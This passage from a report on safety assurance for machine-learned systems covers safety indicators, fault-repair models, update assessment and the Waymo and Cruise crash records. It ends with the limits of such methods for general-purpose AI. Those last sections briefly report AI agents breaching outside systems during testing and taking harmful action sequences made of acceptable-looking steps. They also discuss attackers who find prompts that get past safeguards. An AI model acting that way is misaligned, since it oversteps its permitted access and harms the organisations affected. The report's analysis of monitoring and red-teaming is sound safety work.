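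An indicator can also measure the conditions in which the system operates. Approval of the runway-finding network might depend on the assumption that a low sun over a wet runway occurs on no more than one approach in 10,000, because the network often fails in those conditions. At a new airport, the operator could set a threshold of two such approaches in the first 500. The chance of reaching that threshold is about 0.1% if the assumption holds, but 96% if the conditions occur on one approach in 100. The operator can count these approaches before anybody relies on the network there, by checking other aircraft's approaches against weather records and the position of the sun.

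Both examples are leading indicators, which can give a warning before an accident. Lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, show how safe the system has been. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) cautions against including measures unrelated to safety, such as how smoothly a car takes corners. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking the measurements to the risk model behind the safety case, so that engineers can connect what happens in service with the risk they originally estimated.

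### From an alarm to a withdrawal

An indicator shows that something is wrong but rarely why. The manufacturer usually has the data and knowledge to find the cause, but it also has a commercial interest in the answer. In aviation, the law requires incidents to be reported promptly, and investigators examine them dispassionately. The FAA can then order airlines to correct a fault or work around it, and in extreme cases ground a fleet, as it did with the 737 MAX.

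An operator of a learned component should agree its responses with the regulator before the system enters service, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result. For the systems above, they might be:

| What monitoring shows | Response |
|---|---|
| One car often passes too close to pedestrians | Withdraw that car and check its sensors |
| Breaches rise across the fleet | Reduce speeds while an independent team investigates |
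| Dangerous conditions are more common than assumed at one airport | Stop using the network there until new evidence supports it |
| A failure could have killed somebody and the cause is unknown | Stop the whole fleet |
| Recordings are missing or the software version is uncertain | Exclude those hours from the safety record and repair the logging |

### What repairs are worth

Once engineers remove a software fault, it can't cause another failure. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, therefore argues that a safety case should not assume a fixed failure rate for the software's whole life. In his model, after each failure, engineers find the fault behind it with probability p_diag and, if they find it, repair it correctly with probability p_repair. The probability of removing the fault after any one failure is therefore p_fix = p_diag × p_repair.

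On average, a fault causes 1/p_fix failures before the engineers remove it. If half of all attempts succeed, that means two failures. With N dangerous faults, and a probability p_acc that a failure leads to an accident, the expected number of accidents over the fleet's whole life is

n_acc ≤ N × p_acc / p_fix

The failure rate does not appear in this formula. A fault that often causes failures will show up sooner than one that rarely does, but on average both cause the same number of failures before repair. The bound therefore holds even if the testers worked from a wrong specification and badly underestimated the failure rate, as long as N includes faults in the specification.

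In the simplest version, Bishop assumes that the whole fleet stops after each failure until the engineers attempt a repair, and that their chance of success does not depend on earlier attempts. He also considers a fleet that keeps running during repairs, and there he assumes that repairs introduce no new faults and that an unsuccessful repair leaves the failure rate unchanged.

In his example, a manufacturer sells ten avionics units a month, and each is in use 60% of the time. Every unit has the same dangerous fault, which causes up to one failure per 10,000 hours. Only one failure in ten leads to a successful repair, mainly because investigators must work out what happened from flight recordings. Pilots and other systems prevent an accident in 999 failures out of 1,000. If the fleet stops flying after every failure, the model predicts ten failures and 0.01 accidents, on average, over its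 life. If the fleet keeps flying and each repair takes three months, the totals rise to 21 failures and 0.021 accidents, so there is about a 98% chance that the fault never causes an accident.

Over five years of sales, this gives an average of about 2.7 accidents per billion hours, compared with 100 per billion if nobody repaired the fault. Bishop's own figure is 1.3 because he uses a total of 16 million operating hours, about twice what his formula for the growing fleet gives. With either figure, the risk is much higher at first, because the first aircraft fly at the unrepaired rate of 100 per billion hours, a hundred times the aviation target. Bishop acknowledged this and wrote that regulators did not accept such arguments. He suggested using the model to support a claim that the critical software has no faults, in case that claim is wrong.

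### Repairing a network

In *Software Safety Requirements according to IEC 61508*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bishop (2016) said his argument requires that the wider system have some fallback, that the software have relatively few dangerous faults, and that engineers have a fairly high chance of fixing the faults they find. A learned component with no backup may not meet any of these conditions.

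If every failure causes an accident, p_acc is 1 and even perfect repairs allow one accident per fault. In practice p_acc may be much lower, because many errors occur when nobody is in danger. Of every 1,000 pedestrians a car fails to detect, perhaps only one is in its path. The other 999 errors give engineers a chance to find the fault before it causes an accident, but only if somebody notices them.

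Suppose the operator notices and diagnoses one error in 20, and half of the attempts to retrain the network succeed. Then p_fix is 0.025, and each fault causes an average of 0.04 accidents. That may be tolerable for one fault, but a network with 1,000 separate faults would cause 40 accidents. If the operator diagnosed half of the errors, the total would fall to four. Bishop makes a similar point about aircraft, where sending more data to the flight recorder may cost less than removing more faults before release.

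The assumption that repairs introduce no new faults is especially doubtful for a network. If repairing each fault creates m new ones on average, and those also need repair, N initial faults lead to a total of N/(1 − m). At m = 0.5 the total is twice N, and if m reaches 1 the formula no longer gives a limit.

### Duties to monitor and report

European aviation regulators intend to make monitoring part of the approval of learned components. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the agency might certify an AI-based traffic-detection system early in 2026, with a continuous safety assessment once it was in service. AVweb's September 2026 report, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, covers the agency's draft rules and several AI systems shown at its conference but mentions no such approval,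 so it is unclear whether EASA has certified the system, or on what terms.

Such a system looks for other aircraft that the pilot may not have seen. One example is PilotEye, from Daedalean, which also developed the landing aid described earlier. According to TechRadar's *Daedalean*, PilotEye identifies other aircraft from camera images, and the company's chief executive conceded that the wider product it belongs to was not yet suited to all weather. An operator could assess such a system in service by checking its detections against the positions that many aircraft broadcast by radio and counting the aircraft it missed. The operator would need a separate check for gliders and drones that don't broadcast.

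The EU AI Act has a broader requirement, called post-market monitoring. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, and report serious incidents to national authorities. In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), generally within 30 days of learning about them. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused.

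Reporting rules work only if somebody suspects the device. Doctors who diagnose a tumour a year after a neural network missed it on a scan may not know that software was involved. A low number of reports may therefore mean only that the device's failures are hard to notice.

Missing reports also delay repairs. In Bishop's model, if hospitals report only a tenth of the failures they could report, the manufacturer has a tenth as many chances to find each fault, and the expected number of patients harmed by it rises tenfold. Having specialists re-read a random sample of scans would reduce this delay.

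### Why an update can undo the record

A neural network uses the same parameters to process every image, so engineers cannot trace the effects of retraining as they can trace a change to ordinary code. Training the network on more images of snowy runways changes parameters that it also uses for dry ones, so it may start making mistakes at airports where it has worked well for years.

A lower average error rate can hide these mistakes. Suppose the old version is wrong on 100 of 10,000 test images and the retrained version on 80. The new version may have corrected 60 of the old errors and made 40 new ones. This is fairly good evidence that its error rate is lower, since two equally accurate versions would produce a result at least this favourable only about 3% of the time. But if the 40 new errors all come from one airport, the new version may be much more dangerous there. Kapusta and colleagues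 recommend controlling versions carefully and testing repeatedly to catch such regressions.

The most cautious response to an update is to restart the operating record, because a service history applies to only one stable version. But a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would have to run the same version for 300 days without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per million hours. Developers of language models often release new versions sooner than that.

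Developers can rely on more of the existing service record if they can show that a change affects only part of the system. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for this kind of argument for the British defence laboratory Dstl. It has separate claims that the agreed change is adequate and that the developers will implement and deploy it correctly, and it covers the tools and procedures they use to make changes. Developers of the runway network, for example, could leave it unchanged and add a second network for snow, with a selector that chooses between them. The existing record would still apply to approaches on which the selector uses the old network, but the developers would need new evidence for the selector and the snow network.

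Reviewers can run a retrained network on stored images from the old version's service record. Where it gives the same answers, the old results hold for the new version. This works best for a network that only advises. If the network steers, a different answer would change what the camera sees next, and the stored images can't show that. Replaying the record is also weak evidence if the developers trained the new version on the same images.

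### A replacement believed to be better

Developers usually have some reason to think an update is an improvement. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much confidence in the new version this belief justifies. The assessor states her confidence in a bound on the old version's probability of failure and her confidence that the new version is no worse.

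In one of their examples, the assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new version is no worse. There could be a 1% chance that the first belief is wrong and a separate 10% chance that the second is wrong, so the assessor can count on both being right with a probability of only 89%. In that case the new version fails at most once in 1,000 demands. In the remaining 11%, the worst case is that it always fails. Its expected probability of failure before any testing is therefore

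0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111

A version that fails every time would fail its first test, so this figure falls quickly as the new version handles demands without failing. The table compares the result with a calculation that ignores the old version and starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely.

| Demands handled without failure | Expected probability of failure, using the old version | Ignoring the old version |
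|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.0014 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

The old record makes the figure seven times lower after 100 demands but gives no advantage after 1,000. More testing can never bring the first calculation below 0.001, because in the worst case the old version is exactly as bad as its bound and the new one is no better. The two columns are based on different starting beliefs, and the second is not a worst case. Still, they suggest that an old record is most useful for justifying a new version's first limited period of use, while the new version builds its own record.

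The assessor's exact confidence in the improvement matters less after some testing. If the assessor is only 50% confident that the new version is no worse, the expected probability of failure is 0.51 before testing but about 0.0013 after 1,000 demands. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% may be a cautious choice when developers have fixed a fault in ordinary software, because these fixes usually help more than they harm. For a retrained network, an assessor would want a direct comparison of the two versions, like the one with 10,000 images. Even that comparison mostly covers common errors, so it may miss rare ones that affect safety.

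The limit of 0.001 disappears if the assessor has some confidence that the old version never fails. If that confidence is 50% and the other beliefs are unchanged, the figure after 10,000 demands is 0.000037. Developers of a network can rarely claim such confidence, but if they have the evidence, they could instead describe their beliefs about the old version's failure rate in more detail.

Littlewood and colleagues show that it is too optimistic for an assessor to reuse her beliefs about the old version's failure rate as her starting beliefs about the new one, even when she is certain that the new version is no worse. In one example, the old version is expected to fail about once in 1,000 demands, and the new version then handles 100,000 demands without a failure. Reusing the old beliefs gives an expected failure probability of about one in 112,000. The worst case consistent with what the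 assessor knows is about one in 38,000, three times as high.

Existing rules rely on comparisons of this kind. Littlewood and colleagues mention French railway law, which requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and a US approval route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. They found no case where anyone had put a number on their confidence in such a comparison. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) extends the approach to a wider range of claims, including "proven in use".

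### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law offers another way to handle updates, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan to the FDA with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still need a separate review.

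For a network that reads scans, the update plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners but not extending it to another disease. The plan could require each version to detect a minimum share of cancers in scans the developers have never used, with a separate minimum for each type of scanner so that an improvement on one could not hide a decline on another. The regulator would approve this test in advance, before anyone had seen how future versions behave.

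Such a test becomes weaker if the manufacturer can keep submitting new versions. Suppose it passes 5% of inadequate versions. If the manufacturer submits 20 of these and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same scans weakens the test further, because developers gradually learn which changes improve the score on those particular scans. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, require the manufacturer to report failed ones, and provide new scans for later versions.

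## The operating record of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, probably has the largest service history of any safety-critical learned system. Its cars rely on trained networks to perceive the road. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's own figures. They drove 92 million of those miles in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta.

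### Building the human benchmark

Waymo judges this record against an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The comparison is difficult because driverless operators must report even very minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage-only crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that injure somebody or set off an airbag, for which the two sets of records are more comparable.

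The crash figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. Analysts exclude freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them for a comparison. They divide the number of injury crashes by 0.68 to allow for the 32% that go unreported. They also weight the human rate by where Waymo's cars drive. For example, if human drivers have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six in the centre, and three quarters of Waymo's miles are in the centre, the benchmark is five.

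The calculation counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, both vehicles' miles are in the total. In 2022 Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing Waymo's rate of crashed vehicles with the human rate of crashes would make the company look much worse than it is.

In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving. They sorted Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers into the same eleven types, such as collisions at junctions and collisions with cyclists. Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% below the human benchmark, and its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians was 92% below. Waymo has since used the same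 method on nearly five times the distance.

### What 271 million miles show

The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. They include every crash of each kind, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
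| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The ranges account for chance variation in Waymo's count of three serious crashes. A fleet that averages 8.8 serious crashes over this distance would still have three or fewer 2.5% of the time. Since 8.8 is 15% of the 58 expected from human drivers, the reduction could be as small as 85%. Uncertainty about the human count adds little to the ranges, because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

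Chance cannot explain the difference in injuries. But Waymo's serious-injury count is small enough to change quickly, and two later crashes may add to it. In July 2026, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In November, a car hit a Waymo stopped at a junction in Phoenix, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Even five serious crashes would be far below the benchmark. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report in time, so the published count may be slightly low.

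The reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against a benchmark of 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, against a benchmark of 169. Other drivers were probably at fault in most of the front-to-rear crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

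Waymo's rate of very minor collisions can't be reliably compared with that of human drivers, because people seldom report them. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour.

### A second count, by outsiders

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in a preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised cars from several companies, and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

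Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 203, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (range 60% to 75%). This method requires no assumption about how many crashes people hide, but it relies on the researchers' judgement and on mileage that Waymo supplied.

The two studies use very different human-driver benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weighted the rate towards the streets its cars use. Waymo's cars have an injury crash rate of 0.67 in the city, which is 90% below the first benchmark but only 47% below the second. The choice of benchmark therefore affects the comparison much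 more than the statistical range does.

Empty cars also make the record look safer, since crashes involving them have fewer people to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo, and 81% of those damaged only property, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. If crashes with empty cars had caused injuries as often as those with occupied ones, the reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74% instead of 81%. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by about as much as injuries.

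### Deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a rough check. Human drivers in the areas they studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That is about twice the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts every vehicle in each crash.

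Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so Waymo has had at most three fatal crashes, not counting any without a police report. If it had none, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. The bound would be 1.7 with one fatal crash, 2.3 with two and 2.9 with three. The mileage is therefore large enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate only if Waymo has been in no more than one fatal crash, including any that someone else caused.

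Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about common causes such as speeding and drunkenness, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of fatal mistake that only a driverless car would make.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended conservative Bayesian inference to road testing. They found that prior knowledge can bring substantial advantages if the car's design justifies strong expectations of safety before the tests. Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the car's fatal-crash rate is at most ε, and wants to know whether it is below the human rate, p. After n miles without a fatal crash, the worst case is that a good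 car is exactly as bad as ε and a bad one is barely worse than p. The assessor's confidence that the car beats people is then at least

C = θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

If ε is a tenth of the human rate, an assessor with 90% prior confidence reaches 95% confidence after 38 million miles without a fatal crash, whereas the 3/t rule requires 136 million. An assessor with 50% prior confidence needs 148 million miles, so a prior this weak does not reduce the distance required.

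Fatal crashes change the result sharply. When a record contains failures, the assessor must also state the lowest fatal crash rate the car could possibly have. If that rate is a hundredth of the human one, 90% prior confidence rises to 97% after 271 million miles with one fatal crash, but falls to 25% with two and 0.3% with three. Three crashes would be very surprising for a car a hundred times better than people, and the assessor has given no reason to think that good cars are any worse than that. With a more detailed prior, confidence would fall less.

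### Which software, and which roads?

A service history should cover one stable version, but Waymo pools all its driverless miles across years of changes to software and hardware. The company argues that dividing the miles would weaken the statistics, and that studies of automatic braking also combine products from several manufacturers. Pooling is a reasonable way to assess whether Waymo's service has reduced crashes, but it cannot show that the next release is safe. Waymo says it assesses each release separately, using tests and a safety case.

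The fleet now drives enough miles to check recent versions for common kinds of harm. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the cars drove about 50 million in the next three months. Human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance, 10 of them serious, so a new version that was no better than people would stand out. But human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash, and a version with the same fatality rate would have a one in three chance of finishing the quarter without any.

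New cities raise a similar problem. Waymo's charts show 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta than human drivers would have had, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo also had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had ten, which is strong evidence that its rate there is lower. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not operated. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the record cannot support a claim about winter in Chicago. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

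Even within a city, Waymo cannot adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human traffic counts are annual averages.

### The people behind the car

Waymo's cars can get help from a remote employee in interpreting an unusual scene, so their operating record is evidence about the software and those employees together. Waymo says an outside audit found that the arrangement follows good industry practice. If the company later assigned many more cars to each employee, and answers became slower or less careful, the earlier miles would come from a slightly different system than the one in use.

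The operator also writes the crash reports and supplies the mileage. Federal law requires the reports, and outsiders can download them and repeat Waymo's calculations. But Teoh and colleagues found that nearly all the written accounts were partly blacked out, and a few completely. Waymo also decides which results to feature. In June 2025 it refocused its web page on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), though the figures for less severe crashes can still be downloaded.

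Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car, because police databases leave out vehicles that were not hit. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair but can hide a driverless car's part in a crash. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane because there was no shoulder. About two minutes later an SUV steered around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. Understanding AI's account mentions no contact with the Waymo, so Waymo's rule would exclude the crash, even though the car had left its approved domain and helped to cause it.

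### Stopped school buses

Philip Koopman, the critic of bootstrapping, argues that a lower average crash rate is not enough if a car drives in ways that would be negligent in a human driver, or shifts risk onto a vulnerable group. A fault that Waymo had to correct in late 2025 supports his point. Its cars had repeatedly driven past school buses that were letting children on or off, although American drivers must generally stop for them. In Austin, the school district's bus cameras recorded about 20 cases.

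Waymo changed the software in November, but the district reported more violations afterwards. This first repair had failed, a possibility that Bishop's model of fault removal includes. In December the company filed a recall covering about 3,000 cars. More cases followed, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened an investigation.

The crash statistics did not reveal this fault because passing a stopped bus seldom hurts anybody. Suppose the cars illegally passed one stopped bus every million miles, and one pass in 1,000 hit a child. The fleet would hit a child once every billion miles on average, and would have a 76% chance of covering 271 million miles without doing so. If the fleet drove 50 million miles a quarter, such an accident would still be likely within a few years. A safety performance indicator that counted violations per stopped bus could have exposed the problem within weeks, provided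 the software recognised the buses or somebody else recorded them.

In a separate accident that January, a Waymo near a school in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reported that NHTSA was examining whether the car had been careful enough for a school area. A careful adult might have slowed down for the SUV and the nearby crossing guard.

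The average driver is a lenient standard because the human crash rate includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues write that beating it does not by itself make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re analysed with Waymo, give a partial answer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The comparison with the newest cars adjusts for vehicle quality but not for how well people drive.

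### Cruise and the staged permits

California admits driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers, first in a pilot service and then in full deployment. These stages resemble bootstrapping, but the state does not calculate the size of each stage from the failure-free miles before it.

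Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, had reached the last stage by the summer of 2023. On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Its software had not recognised that she was underneath, and carried out a manoeuvre that is normally safe after a collision.

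Cruise's first reports to federal regulators about its October 2023 crash in San Francisco left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California officials also accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Later that month the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company took its driverless cars off the road across the country. In 2024 Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of that year.

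The omission damaged the service history more than the crash did. An assessor can add one accident to a service history and recalculate, but when an operator leaves out the worst part of an accident, all its other reports become doubtful. The altered manufacturing files at Le Creusot cast similar doubt on the safety case for reactor parts.

Cruise's mileage had never been strong evidence that its cars had a low rate of serious crashes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) draws on about 750,000 driverless miles that Cruise had reported in San Francisco. By Waymo's benchmark for the city, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 75% chance of covering that distance without a serious-injury crash. The permit for full deployment therefore had to be based mostly on other evidence.

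### Companies that publish no mileage

Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's in San Francisco. They could compare the two because California's passenger-service rules required both companies to report their miles. They also found that test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as ordinary human drivers, though that rate reflects the car and the safety driver together.

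No national rule requires mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues found ten crashes serious enough to report to the police for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, and ten for all the smaller operators combined. Without mileage, nobody can tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. The comparison can show, for example, that an operator has an unusually large share of junction crashes, but the same share could come from a safe fleet or a dangerous one.

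Waymo's record supports no claim about its competitors, because their cars have different sensors, software and approved conditions. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every operator to report its monthly mileage, divided by location and by whether a person was supervising. They also warn that reading crash reports one by one will become impractical as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

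## Why general-purpose AI strains these methods

Waymo's cars do one job in a few cities, and the company records every mile. A language model may draft a will, correct a bank's software and answer a question about chest pain within the same minute. Developers also use language models to build agents, which work towards a goal by taking many actions, such as running programs or sending messages, with little supervision. Review, service history and limits on use can still provide evidence about such systems, but the conditions that make that evidence valid are much harder to meet.

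### A job nobody has specified

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, but a general-purpose model has no given context. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that its hazards depend on how people use it, so its built-in protections have to work everywhere. A general-purpose tool will also face more demands than any single application, so they suggest that it should perhaps meet a stricter standard, even though it seems harder to assure.

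A model's input is often not enough to determine what the task is for. A request to rewrite an essay may come from a student who is not a native speaker or from a plagiarist. The same output is acceptable in the first case but not in the second, and a guard that checks only the text can't distinguish the two.

The missing context also makes failure rates measured in testing less reliable, as a move to a new airport could for the runway-finding network. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice on 1% of questions about mixing two kinds of medicine and makes no other serious mistakes. If these questions make up one in a million requests during testing, but one in 1,000 in an app that a pharmacy chain later builds on the model, the rate of serious failures rises a thousandfold even though the model hasn't changed.

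Bloomfield and Rushby think the number of tests needed might be manageable, because people may accept less assurance from a general-purpose tool than from an aircraft. But it is hard to make the tests broad enough when nobody knows what the tool will be used for. Published benchmarks don't solve this problem because they are not random samples of real use. Bloomfield and Rushby say typical benchmarking is not statistically valid testing.

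### Millions of answers, few of them checked

New versions arrive quickly. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later that month and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. In 2025, the company had already turned to automated tests to keep up with frequent updates, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, which also mentioned reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews.

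If each version needs its own service record, a few weeks would be far too short for a fleet of cars to build one. A popular chatbot that receives 10 million requests a day would take only about seven hours to handle the 3 million that a limit of one failure in a million requires. But, as with medical scans, only the answers that somebody checks count as evidence. If specialists check 10,000 randomly chosen answers from each version and find no serious error, the developer can claim less than one serious error in about 3,300 answers. Users will report some mistakes in the other answers, but they may miss others because people often ask a question when they don't know the answer. Other AI models could check far more answers than specialists can, though they would miss some of the errors they share with the model under test.

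With agents, it is not obvious whether to count actions or tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes tasks in which each step looked acceptable but the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. A log of a million permitted actions may therefore contain failed tasks. Counting actions also gives a lower rate of harm than counting tasks. An agent that does something harmful once in 100,000 actions, and takes 1,000 actions per task, does something harmful in about 1% of its tasks.

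*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had breached outside organisations' systems during testing. It also reports that in late September OpenAI was still reviewing its models' past activity and said it might find more incidents. So even a developer with full access to an agent's logs can have an incomplete record of its failures.

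### Harms too severe to learn from

Engineers improved boilers and aircraft partly by studying accidents. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and nobody can plan to learn from several accidents of that size. Bishop's argument about repairs, in which each fault causes a few failures before engineers remove it, is reassuring only if almost all of those failures are harmless.

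Large volumes of use, which help with ordinary mistakes, make this problem worse. Bloomfield and Rushby's most demanding level of assurance, which they call speculative, is one failure in a trillion. A service with a billion requests a day would reach a trillion in under three years. To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% a year, it would need a failure rate below one in 36 trillion requests. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence from failure-free operation alone would take 300 years.

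Conservative Bayesian inference could reduce this figure if a design review supplied enough prior confidence. But Bloomfield and Rushby consider that confidence hard to justify, because developers have limited control over what a network learns and little ability to inspect it. In 2024 Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It said a safety case should ideally support a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but it only sketched how such an argument might go.

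Near misses are more common than catastrophes, and a developer can count them. For example, it could record how often a user obtained part of a dangerous procedure before a safeguard stopped the conversation. These counts can show that a safeguard is getting worse, but without any catastrophes to compare them with, nobody knows how many near misses to expect for each catastrophe.

### When an attacker chooses the inputs

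A service record covers the mix of inputs that people have sent, and attackers change that mix. Suppose only one ordinary request in a quadrillion makes a model give usable instructions for a weapon. At a billion ordinary requests a day, this would happen about once every 2,700 years. But an attacker who finds the right wording can send it every time and publish it for others. The failure rate is then practically zero for ordinary users and 100% for the attacker, and a longer clean record from ordinary users does not lower the attacker's rate.

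This is why security needs its own evidence. Developers can pay people to attack a model (red teaming) and record how much effort the attacks took. Suppose 20 testers spend 500 hours each and never get past the safeguards. If every hour has the same chance of success, the 3/t rule gives 95% confidence that such testers would need more than about 3,300 hours on average to succeed. Even an average of 3,300 hours offers little protection once the model is public. At that average, if 10,000 equally skilled people each try for an hour, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them succeeds.

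The assumption that users and testers are equally skilled can be wrong in either direction. Most of the public are less skilled than professional testers, but a few may be more skilled, and all of them can use methods invented after the test. The model may also change. Bloomfield and Rushby note that adapting a model to a specific purpose can accidentally weaken its protections, so a customer who does this can't rely on the original test result.

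A developer whose testers do succeed can estimate how many weaknesses remain from how fast the testers find new ones. If they find 20 in the first 1,000 hours, ten in the next 1,000 and five in the next, and the number keeps halving, about five remain. The developer can also estimate the chance that the next success will be of a new kind. This estimate, known as Good–Turing, is roughly the share of successes so far whose kind has appeared only once. If testers have broken the safeguards 100 times, and eight of those successes each used a method seen in no other success, the chance is about 8%.

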